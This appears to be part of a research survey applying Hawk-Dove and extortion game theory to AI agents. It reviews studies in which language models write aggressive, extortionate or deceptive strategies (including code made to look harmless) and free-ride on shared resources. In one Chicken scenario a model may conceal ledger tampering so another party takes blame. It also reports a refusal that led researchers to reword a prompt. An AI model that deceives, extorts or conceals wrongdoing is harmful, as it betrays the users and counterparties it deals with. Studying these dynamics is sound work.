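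These thresholds assume random encounters, Retaliators that always recognise and answer an attack, and Bullies that escape before being harmed. The table also assumes that a Retaliator loses nothing by letting the other side strike first. In the 1973 simulation, letting Hawks strike first left Retaliators slightly worse off, with an average payoff of −22.3 against Hawks, compared with −19.5 for other Hawks.

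### False alarms

A Retaliator can mistake an innocent action for an attack. A purchasing agent might, for example, take a rival's automatic retry after a dropped connection for an attempt to push in. Suppose that 5% of otherwise peaceful encounters involving a Retaliator contain such a false alarm. Two Retaliators then fight, and their average falls from 2 to

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (−3) = 1.75

A Dove yields when a Retaliator mistakenly attacks it, so a Dove among Retaliators averages 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. Doves now have an advantage, so they spread without relying on chance.

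Doves don't take over completely, because a Retaliator that reacts to a false alarm wins the whole prize from a Dove. A Retaliator among Doves averages 2.1 because it in effect plays Hawk in 5% of encounters and Dove in the rest. If no other strategies are present, the Retaliators' share settles at V/C, or 40%, as the Hawks' share does in the basic game. A lower error rate slows the approach to 40% but doesn't change the final share. At 40%, there are enough Retaliators to keep out Hawks but not Bullies.

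Bullies can therefore return, but they remain rare in this example. Whenever a Bully meets a Retaliator, it gives up the prize of 4, so Retaliators do better and their share rises again. With all four strategies available, the population has a stable mix of about 51% Retaliators, 48% Doves, just under 1% Bullies and no Hawks. Clashes occur in 1.3% of encounters, compared with 16% in the mix of Hawks and Doves, and all of them start with a false alarm.

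A harsher penalty for losing a fight increases the expected damage here. If C rises from 10 to 40, the stable share of Bullies rises to about 11%, because Retaliators need to gain more from Bullies to offset their more damaging mistakes. Clashes remain at 1.3% of encounters, so the expected damage per encounter quadruples from 0.13 to 0.53. In the basic game, the same change cuts the damage from 1.6 to 0.4.

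The calculation assumes that a Retaliator fights to the end once it misreads an opponent. Agents that checked before fighting, or stopped when the opponent backed off, would lose less to false alarms.

### Punishing those who don't punish

Doves can spread among Retaliators because nobody penalises an agent for leaving the fighting to others. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies a similar problem in a simulated farming economy. Agents grow barley or hops and need a partner with the other crop to make beer. Each agent then divides its beer between humans and expanding its own farm. Generosity to humans slows an agent's growth, so selection favours selfish agents unless the others refuse to trade with them, a response that takes the place of the costly fight in the Hawk-Dove game.

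An agent that gives to humans and refuses selfish partners plays roughly the part of a Retaliator. Chassang proves that a population of such agents is not stable, because an agent that drops the refusal rule loses nothing by it. Requiring partners to have the refusal rule doesn't solve the problem, since agents can drop the new requirement without penalty. A recursive rule does work, in which each agent refuses any partner whose rules, including this one, are weaker than its own. If these "norm enforcers" give half their beer to humans, they out-earn selfish agents as long as selfish agents make up less than a third of the population.

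That protection is weaker when the population is small and new variants keep appearing. Selfish agents can take over once they reach a third of the population, while norm enforcers need two-thirds to return. Chassang's formula implies that, with ten agents and very rare mutations, norm enforcers prevail only about 0.2% of the time in the long run.

Chassang's remedy is a pragmatic enforcer, which gives to humans and refuses to trade with other types only when its own type is common enough. When its type is in the minority, it trades with everyone and gives humans nothing. With only pragmatic and selfish agents in the model, the population is entirely pragmatic at least half the time, provided that the thresholds for giving and refusing are high enough and mutations are very rare.

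Chassang also ran the economy with language-model agents, using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. Each set of starting rules was tested in ten runs, each with 100 farms and 100 rounds. The agents could revise their rules after every round.

| Starting rules | Share of beer given to humans | Units of beer given to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to humans | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse selfish partners | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
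| Also refuse partners who don't enforce | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

The norm enforcers gave a larger share of their beer than the simpler enforcers but hardly more beer in total, because they turned down so many trades. Generosity declined over time under all four sets of rules. The pragmatic agents also departed from the theory, since they always gave something to humans and judged how common enforcement was from the average amount given.

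Agents in this economy can read a partner's rules before deciding whether to trade. Chassang notes that a developer may publish its model's principles, as Anthropic does for Claude, but outsiders would struggle to check whether those principles govern every decision.

### Recognition and labels

Agents could also act on a simpler fact about an opponent, namely which developer built it. The market-share limit on shipping Hawks does not apply to Hawks that spare their own developer's agents. Among Doves, a developer with a third of the market would earn its customers an average of 3.3 with such Hawks, compared with 1.7 if its Hawks also fought each other. Recognition doesn't help against outsiders that fight back, and escalating against outsiders stops being worthwhile once more than 28.6% of them are Retaliators. The strategy also works badly if every developer adopts it. With five equal developers,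 80% of encounters would be clashes, and the average payoff would be −2.

Opponents may also copy the tag that agents use to recognise each other. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) discusses this problem for exploiters that cooperate with opponents carrying the same tag. If others copy it, the group has to agree on a new one. The paper also finds that such a strategy has the advantage only while it alone can recognise itself.

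A label can instead prevent fights by settling who yields. Under the bourgeois strategy, for example, the later arrival yields. Maynard Smith and Parker show that any visible difference can serve as the label, even one unrelated to strength or to the value of the prize. Normally, both a convention and its reverse are stable. When contestants differ in strength or in how much they stand to gain, a convention that favours the weaker side, or the one with less to gain, can sometimes be stable, although Maynard Smith and Parker think it unlikely to arise in nature.

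Such conventions withstand errors better than Retaliators do. Suppose that in a share e of encounters, both agents believe they arrived first and escalate. Agents that follow the bourgeois strategy then average a payoff of 2 − 5e, while a lone Dove among them averages 1 − e. Doves can therefore spread only if e exceeds 25%, whereas any rate of false alarms lets them spread among Retaliators.

The choice of label also affects fairness. A convention based on developers' names would give one company's customers the prize in every contest with a particular rival, whereas one based on who arrives first would give each side the prize about half the time. Maynard Smith and Parker observe that selection favours a physical feature, such as skin colour, if it settles contests in its owner's favour. Among AI agents, a similar pressure would lead users to switch to the favoured brand, or other agents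 to pose as it.

Agents can also benefit from a label that advertises aggression, because the best reply to a known Hawk is to retreat. Maynard Smith and Price saw that this rewards bluffing, and that widespread bluffing then rewards opponents who call the bluff. They suggested that a signal of recklessness works best when it cannot be faked. As a possible example, they gave musth, a periodic state in which a dark fluid runs down a male elephant's face and other elephants keep away.

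Early experimental evidence suggests that learning agents can develop conventions based on identity. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) introduces an environment called Chicken Coop, which pairs agents at random for single rounds of Chicken. The agents learn from their rewards by trial and error and can see only their opponent's identity. All 300 runs ended in a dominance hierarchy, in which one member of each pair was clearly more aggressive than the other. Most runs produced a unique hierarchy, so an agent's rank seems to have depended largely on chance events during learning. Some hierarchies ranked all the agents from top to bottom, and others contained loops.

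Rachum and colleagues also found that when they moved some experienced agents into a group of untrained ones, the untrained agents learned the same hierarchy, so a hierarchy could outlast the agents that created it. In preliminary experiments, higher learning rates made hierarchies unstable. The study shows that agents can learn whom to yield to without instruction, but its agents were small programs that began without habits, and each had its own identity. Agents built on language models start with a default disposition, and many share a developer.

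### Extortion in repeated encounters

When the same two agents meet many times, an exploiter can mix sharing with escalation so that yielding remains the opponent's best choice. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An extortioner chooses its next move by chance, with probabilities that depend only on the previous round. The right probabilities guarantee that

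extortioner's average − B = χ × (opponent's average − B)

whatever the opponent does. B is a baseline payoff, and χ, which is greater than 1, sets how much the extortioner demands.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) prove this kind of relation in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. Their proof carries over to any game with two players and two actions, although the probabilities it requires are not always possible. *Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games* (2014) applies the approach to Hawk-Dove and Chicken.

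In the Hawk-Dove game with V = 4 and C = 10, take a baseline of 0, which an agent can always secure by playing Dove, and set χ to 3. The following rules then work:

- After both sides shared, play Dove with probability 2/3.
- After escalating against an opponent that yielded, play Dove with probability 1/3.
- After a clash, play Dove with probability 1/2.
- After yielding to an opponent that escalated, always play Hawk.

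Against an opponent that always plays Dove, this extortioner averages 3 per round and the opponent averages 1. The opponent can't do better, because every clash lowers its average. The extortioner also loses three times as much as an opponent that always plays Hawk, averaging −2 to the Hawk's −0.67.

Two extortioners of this type both average 0, because each can earn three times as much as the other only if both earn 0. Extortioners therefore lose their advantage as they spread, and in a population that otherwise always plays Dove, they stop spreading at 50%. An agent that plays tit for tat, starting peacefully and then copying its opponent's last move, also holds the extortioner to an average of 0. Tit-for-tat agents average 2 with each other and with Doves, so they keep this extortioner out if they make up more than a third of the population.

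Hilbe and colleagues found similar limits in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Extortioners did well in very small populations, where beating the opponent matters more than earning a lot, but had no such advantage in populations larger than about ten. In larger populations, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one always earned more than they did. Extortioners could still help cooperation spread by breaking up populations of defectors, which more cooperative strategies then replaced.

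An opponent that learns and cares only about its own payoff will come to cooperate fully with an extortioner, which is what the extortioner needs. But when Hilbe and colleagues let two separate populations evolve against each other, neither could extort the other if both adapted at the same speed. When one adapted more slowly, it ended up with over 90% of the surplus on average. The faster population gained at first by adjusting to its opponents, and the slower one then learned to extort it. A model that stays the same between releases could be the slower side against agents that learn from each encounter. In bargaining tournaments, a rigid bargainer also beat some language models.

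Opponents can also refuse to yield. *Outlearning extortioners* studies "unbending" strategies, which can foster fairness and cooperation when used against extortioners. In experiments with people, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that extortion did better than a generous strategy if the game was long enough and the players knew that their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. People dealing with an AI agent usually know that it is one, so they may be easier to extort than the population models imply.

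The incentives of the extortioner's owner also matter. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that opponents find it harder to discipline an extortioner that earns a bonus for being ahead. A developer competing with rivals for users has this kind of incentive.

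## Simulations in which strategies written by language models compete and spread

In theory, agents that fight back can protect a peaceful population. Several research groups have tested whether language models produce such agents by asking models to write strategies for a repeated game, playing the strategies against each other and letting the higher-scoring ones multiply. Aggressive strategies usually die out, because the strategies that models write when asked to cooperate also retaliate. Aggression does much better when players can't tell who exploited them or are unlikely to meet again. Most of the games are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the results are better evidence of when exploiters can invade than of how often two Hawks would clash.

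### From a prompt to a population

Earlier experiments had usually asked a model to choose one move at a time, and models often missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had the models write complete strategies in advance. Their method has four steps:

1. The researchers give a model the rules of the game and ask it to describe, in plain English, a strategy that is aggressive, cooperative or neutral. They collect 25 strategies for each of these attitudes.
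2. OpenAI's GPT-4o turns each description into a program that decides whether to cooperate or defect from the moves so far.
3. The programs play matches of 1,000 rounds. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator gets nothing.
4. A Moran process, a standard model of selection in small populations, determines which attitude spreads.

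The wording of the request varied. The Default prompt describes the game directly. The Refine prompt also has the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. The Prose prompt disguises the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, and the model then adapts its plan to the game. One early Prose scenario concerned academics who could share or hide their findings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering.

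The Moran process starts with 12 agents. Each agent has an attitude and draws one of that attitude's 25 strategies at random for every match. After all the agents have played each other, the simulation picks one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. This repeats until all 12 agents share an attitude. If attitudes made no difference to payoffs, each would take over with a probability equal to its starting share. Four aggressive agents out of 12 would then take over in a third of runs, so a lower figure means selection works against aggression.

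An attitude that dies out never returns, so every run ends with a single attitude. The results therefore could not show a lasting mix, like the 40% Hawks of the basic model, even if the payoffs favoured one. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out that the Moran process is also limited because players never decide whether to accept a new strategy. This assumption suits animals, which can't choose their parents, better than users, who can decline to switch agents.

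Willis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 100 runs for each condition. When runs started with four agents of each attitude, aggressive agents took over in 4% to 19% of them, depending on the model and prompt. When eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, they took over in 35% to 66% of runs, which is still no more than would be expected by chance.

### Four newer models

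Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) extended the experiment to GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 500 runs for each condition. The balanced populations had four agents of each attitude, and the others had eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents (8:2:2). In the noisy conditions, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. The table shows how often aggression took over.

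| Model | Prompt | Balanced | Balanced, noise | 8:2:2 | 8:2:2, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Default | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| | Prose | 5% | 28% | 32% | 64% |
| | Refine | 23% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Default | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| | Prose | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| | Refine | 21% | 36% | 56% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
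| | Prose | 19% | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| | Refine | 27% | 32% | 62% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Default | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| | Prose | 12% | 31% | 46% | 66% |
| | Refine | 4% | 25% | 28% | 60% |

Without noise, aggression always did worse than its starting share. In the balanced populations, the cooperative attitude won most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude won most often for the other two. Cooperation took over most often with GPT-5.4 Mini's Refine strategies, in 70% of runs.

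The 77% for Gemini 2.5 Flash is less alarming than it looks because that population was already two-thirds aggressive. Averaged over the 12 combinations, noise raises the aggressive share from 13% to 29% in balanced populations and from 42% to 65% in the others. Both noisy averages are close to the starting shares of 33% and 67%. Noise therefore seems mainly to weaken selection, so whichever attitude starts in the majority tends to win by chance. Only the two Gemini 2.5 Flash results, 77% and 73%, are clearly above 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 70% could easily be sampling error.

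The payoffs in the 2025 experiment fit this reading. With GPT-4o's Default strategies, cooperators earned 0.91 more per round from each other than an aggressor earned from them, and noise cut that advantage to 0.45. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise makes aggression harder to recognize, because a player can't be sure whether a defection was deliberate. Some strategies also reacted badly to accidents, much as Retaliators lose payoff to false alarms. Two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative Default strategies averaged 2.99 against each other without noise and 2.07 with it.

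### Why none of these populations plays Hawk-Dove

Each round is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a match of 1,000 rounds can have a different payoff structure. The match would be a Hawk-Dove game if an aggressor earned more against a cooperator than cooperators earned against each other, and a cooperator earned more against an aggressor than aggressors earned against each other.

Zúñiga Bolívar reports the average payoff per round for each pairing without noise. In all 12 combinations, aggressors earn less from cooperators than cooperators earn from each other, so none is a Hawk-Dove game. The next table compares three of these combinations with the basic Hawk-Dove example, where V = 4 and C = 10. The payoff scales differ, so only the order within each row matters.

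| | Aggressor against aggressor | Aggressor against cooperator | Cooperator against aggressor | Cooperator against cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk-Dove | −3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Refine | 2.43 | 2.82 | 2.77 | 3.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Default | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prose | 1.29 | 1.80 | 0.99 | 2.57 |

In nine of the 12 combinations, including the Claude and GPT rows above, cooperators do better than aggressors against both types of opponent, so selection works against aggression however common it is. In the other three, aggressors do better against aggressors and cooperators do better against cooperators. Each type therefore has the advantage when it is common, and a mixed population moves towards all aggressors or all cooperators, depending on where it starts. In Hawk-Dove, by contrast, each type has the advantage when it is rare, which keeps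 a mix stable.

The starting share that aggressors need follows from the payoffs. Leaving out neutral agents, let a be the share of aggressors in a large population. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's Prose strategies, aggressors earn more than cooperators if

1.290a + 1.796(1 − a) > 0.985a + 2.574(1 − a)

This holds when a is above about 72%. The threshold is about 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's Prose strategies and 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash's Refine strategies. A few aggressors entering a peaceful population would fail in every case.

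The threshold is lower in a population of 12 because agents don't play themselves. With eight aggressors and four cooperators, an aggressor has seven aggressors among its 11 opponents, while a cooperator has eight. Gemini 2.5 Flash's Prose aggressors then earn slightly more than the cooperators, 1.47 per round compared with 1.42. The difference hardly affects selection, since the simulation would pick an aggressor to copy 67.5% of the time and to remove 66.7% of the time. That agrees with the 65% takeover rate in the 8:2:2 runs without noise. With GPT-5.4 Mini's Default strategies, the simulation would copy an aggressor only about 57% of the time, and aggression took over in 22% of runs.

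### Cooperators that retaliate

Aggression fails because the "cooperative" strategies retaliate, unlike Doves. Willis and colleagues observed that both cooperative and neutral strategies usually start by cooperating and then broadly follow tit for tat, copying the opponent's last move. Zúñiga Bolívar's figures for the Default prompt show how closely the cooperators match their opponents.

| Share of rounds in which | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Mini |
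|---|---|---|---|---|
| aggressors cooperate with cooperators | 29.7% | 8.7% | 62.9% | 2.5% |
| cooperators cooperate with aggressors | 29.8% | 8.8% | 63.0% | 2.6% |
| cooperators cooperate with each other | 99.1% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a follow-up on Chinese models, contains an even plainer case, in which the aggressive Default strategies of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max never cooperated. Against cooperators they averaged 1.004 per round, which is what a player gets by earning 5 once and then 1 in each of the remaining 999 rounds, so the cooperators gave way for only one round. Against a true Dove, which always gives way, they would have earned 5 in every round.

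Retaliation was less complete in the combination where aggression did best. Gemini 2.5 Flash's Prose aggressors earned 0.81 more per round than the cooperators they faced. A lone defector earns 5 more than its partner, so the share of rounds in which the aggressors exploited the cooperators must have been about 16 percentage points higher than the share in which the cooperators exploited them.

The neutral strategies in these experiments come closest to showing a model's default disposition, because the prompt asks for neither aggression nor cooperation. With the Default prompt, they cooperated with each other in 88% to 100% of rounds and retaliated about as strictly as the cooperative strategies. This suggests that models tend to write Retaliators when they aren't asked to be aggressive or cooperative. But retaliating is in a player's own interest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model that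 writes tit for tat for that game might still yield in Hawk-Dove.

### Large groups where nobody knows who defected

Many AI agents may share a resource without meeting in pairs. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service that slows down for everyone if too many assistants send requests at once. The assistants are anonymous and can't negotiate. Each can take as much as possible for its own user or hold back to keep the service fast.

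Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three group games, each lasting 20 rounds. For each game, each model wrote 512 "Collective" strategies, meant to benefit the group, and 512 "Selfish" ones. After each round, players learned only how many others had cooperated.

- In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides the result equally.
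- In the collective risk game, a player also keeps or contributes 1 unit, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows, and each can harvest with restraint or take twice as much. If everyone takes the larger amount from a full stock, it never recovers.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. After a few games in random groups, each user compared payoffs with another user chosen at random and was more likely to copy that user's setup if that user had earned more. Occasionally a user's model or attitude changed at random. Unlike the Moran simulations, this process could settle on a mixture, and it put different developers' agents into the same groups. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows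 and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Group size | Users with Collective agents | Welfare | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, Selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, Selfish (38%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, Selfish (80%) |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, Collective (43%) |
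| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, Selfish (38%) |

Because players are anonymous, they can't retaliate against defectors alone. In a two-player game, tit for tat punishes only the player who defected. But if a player in a group of 64 learns that 60 of the other 63 contributed, it can punish the three defectors only by withholding its own contribution, which mostly hurts the 60 who contributed and may lead them to stop too. The models' Collective strategies tended to tolerate free-riders. In the four-player public goods game, Claude's and GPT's were closest to a rule of cooperating whenever at least one of the other three players had just cooperated, while Gemini's were closer to requiring that all three had.

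The study doesn't isolate the effect of anonymity, since players in groups of four also saw only totals. Larger groups also changed the incentives, because a contributor to the public good gets back half a unit of its own contribution in a group of four but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. Small groups also help cooperators through what Willis and colleagues call group selection. By chance, some groups of four consist entirely of Collective agents and do so well that other users copy them, whereas a group of 64 is almost always mixed.

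The collective risk game comes closest to Hawk-Dove. A player whose contribution would bring the group up to the required half earns 2 by contributing and 1 by refusing, much as yielding to a Hawk is better than fighting it. If enough others contribute, refusing earns more. Yet over 90% of users in the large-group version ended up with Selfish agents, and welfare was about the same as if nobody ever contributed.

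The difference lies in who bears the losses. Hawks earn less as they spread because two Hawks that clash bear the damage themselves. But when too few players contribute, everyone in the group loses the 2 units, and the free-riders still earn 1 more than the contributors beside them. Users who copy whoever earns more will drift towards free-riding even as the whole group gets poorer. Among AI agents on a shared service, fights would likewise stop limiting the spread of Hawks if the damage were spread over all the service's users.

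Stronger selection generally reduced the share of Collective agents further. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, both of which would slow imitation.

Selection can also change behaviour that no one is rewarding. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that answered arithmetic questions for money and differed only in their instructions. New agents with altered copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. In one market, agents paid for each token (unit of text) they produced but faced no penalty for wrong answers. Over 25 rounds, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. The agents never learned the payment rule or saw their results. Competition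 on price could similarly change how readily agents escalate if escalating made them cheaper or more expensive to run.

### Models that choose each move

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) let models choose every move in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and told them only to maximise their score. Most tournaments began with two copies each of one Google model, one OpenAI model and ten classic strategies such as tit for tat. After each round of matches, each type's numbers changed in proportion to the square of its average score relative to the mean for all types. The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each move. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini in the tournaments without added mutation.

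| Chance of ending after each move | Gemini's cooperation rate | GPT's cooperation rate | Final copies of Gemini, out of 24 | Final copies of GPT, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

Retaliation deters a defector only if the match is likely to continue. Suppose a match ends after each move with probability p. Two tit-for-tat players each earn an average total of 3/p. A player that always defects against tit for tat earns 5 on the first move and 1 on each later move, or 5 + (1 − p)/p on average. Constant defection therefore earns more than mutual cooperation when p is above 50%. When p is 75%, it earns about 5.3 compared with 4, but when p is 10%, it earns 14 compared with 30.

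Gemini's behaviour changed in line with this calculation, while GPT-4o mini cooperated most when cooperation was most dangerous. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini never defected unless its opponent had defected first, and a typical match ended before it could reply, so in practice it was a Dove. It disappeared by the third of five phases. Gemini survived alongside eight copies of suspicious tit for tat, which opens by defecting and then copies its opponent. Since Gemini defected almost every time, players in nearly all matches between the survivors would have scored about 1 per move, the payoff for mutual defection.

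The same disposition in a deployed agent may therefore be safe between regular trading partners but easy to exploit in one-off encounters. The evidence for how completely Gemini won is weaker, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, with 24 agents and a rule that exaggerated small differences. In the 75% tournament, Gemini averaged 2.21 points per move and GPT averaged 2.17.

A final tournament included models from three developers, starting with four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. They played against each other, a random player and a Bayesian program that guessed its opponent's strategy, also with four copies each. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, and all three models cooperated in more than 92% of moves. They differed most in how they responded to being exploited. Claude cooperated on the next move 63%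 of the time, GPT 47% and Gemini 9%. Gemini, the least forgiving of the three, finished with six copies, as did the Bayesian program. Claude, the most forgiving, finished with five, and GPT with three.

### Agents that read each other's code

An agent that can read its opponent's program can respond before it is attacked. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether this openness favours cooperation. They first gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names from the code, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name.

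The researchers then had agents built on the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs that received the opponent's code as input. The programs played ten rounds, then each agent saw the results and wrote a new program, for a total of ten programs per run. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone. Others were allowed to deceive, for example by writing code that looked harmless. A third type simply maximised its payoff.

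Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly, but they did not earn much more than them. Programs relied less on reading code after the first meeting, as agents increasingly based their plans on what had already happened.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs for each pairing into the replicator equation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player, agents that simply maximised their own payoff took over. They suggest that cooperative agents may do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because programs like tit for tat are effective and easy to write, while an equivalent for the Coin Game has to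 track positions and movement. The agents could read their opponents' code and all ran on the same model, but this did not guarantee cooperation.

The analysis treats each pairing's average payoff as fixed, although the agents kept rewriting their programs. It identifies which populations would be stable if those averages stayed the same.

### Where the studies disagree about developers

Payne and Alloui-Cros found Google's models ruthless and OpenAI's cooperative. In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar found a similar ranking, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the most aggressive and GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative, and cited Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments as independent support. But in the large-group simulations, GPT-5.4 Mini's Selfish strategies spread furthest in two of the three games, and Gemini's strategies sustained the public good best, even in groups of only Selfish agents.

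The conflicting findings on GPT-5.4 Mini may come from a single trait. When asked to be aggressive with the Default prompt, it wrote strategies that almost never cooperated. Against opponents that retaliate, such strategies earn little more than 1 per round and die out, which makes the model look cooperative in a Moran process. In a large anonymous group, no one can single them out, so near-constant defection scores well. A takeover rate in the Moran simulations mostly measures how well a model's aggressive strategies perform against its own retaliatory ones, and is only weak evidence of how readily the model would be aggressive without being asked.

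An older experiment gives yet another ranking. As Pilgrim and colleagues recount, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a donation game over ten generations, with the more successful half surviving each time. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o and did not rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5. New agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from survivors, so some of the change could have come from how models rewrite strategies rather than from selection. To guard against this in their own experiment, Pilgrim and colleagues included populations in which agents survived at random. Accuracy in those populations rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant, but it shows how much a population might drift without selection for the trait.

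In the May 2026 results, the developer explains only part of the variation in takeover rates. In the 8:2:2 populations without noise, average rates range from 32% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When averaged by prompt instead of by model, they range from 24% for Default to 51% for Refine. By these averages, Gemini 3.1 Pro is also more aggressive than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which leads only when noise is added. Each model also turned its own strategy descriptions into code, so weak programming could be mistaken for a peaceful disposition.

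Zúñiga Bolívar removed that last problem in the August follow-up by having GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for all four Chinese models. With balanced populations, the Default prompt and no noise, aggression took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max, 2% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, 8% for Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Differences between developers remain, then, even when one model writes all the code. The average was 5%, the same as for the four American models in May, so a developer's country is a poor predictor of its models' strategies. The highest rate in the follow-up was 80%, for GLM-5.1's Prose strategies with an aggressive majority and noise. None of the follow-up's 12 combinations of model and prompt had Hawk-Dove payoffs either.

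Every population in the May and August simulations came from a single model, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves mixed populations to future work. A model whose aggressive strategies fail against its own strict retaliators might still exploit another developer's more forgiving agents, which these takeover rates do not measure.

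## How often language models escalate in games of Chicken

Several experiments in 2026 had language models play Chicken, which has Hawk-Dove payoffs. None of the simulations above had those payoffs, so they could not show how often two aggressive agents would collide. Most models nearly always yielded, but a few escalated in a large share of cases. Models that swerved against an unknown opponent often went straight when the researchers told them the opponent would swerve.

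### Realistic high-stakes scenarios

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models what to do in 379 Chicken scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios, each in two versions of about 300 words, one for each side. In one scenario that appears to fit the structure of Chicken, two payment processors find that someone has tampered with their shared ledger. Each can report the problem or keep quiet. A company does best by keeping quiet while the other reports and takes the blame, but if neither reports, both risk catastrophic sanctions. The Hawkish choice in such scenarios is the reckless one, in this case keeping quiet, and need not involve attacking anybody.

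Each model answered separately for each side, so it in effect played against itself. The researchers paired these answers, which produced 5,685 pairs of choices. Both sides yielded in 77% of the pairs, and exactly one side yielded in 13%. The remaining 10% were clashes, refusals and answers that matched neither action.

| Model | Both yield | One yields | Clash or no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
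| Claude 4.5 Opus | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 92% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 39% | 21% |
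| Qwen3 30B | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 31% | 42% |

Five models account for most of the last column. For Grok 4.1 Fast, nearly all of the 21% must be clashes, because its score on the whole benchmark is the same whether unusable answers count as wrong or are left out. Leaving them out raises Qwen3 30B's score from 33% to 43%, so between a fifth and a quarter of its answer pairs were unusable, and many of its apparent clashes may be formatting failures.

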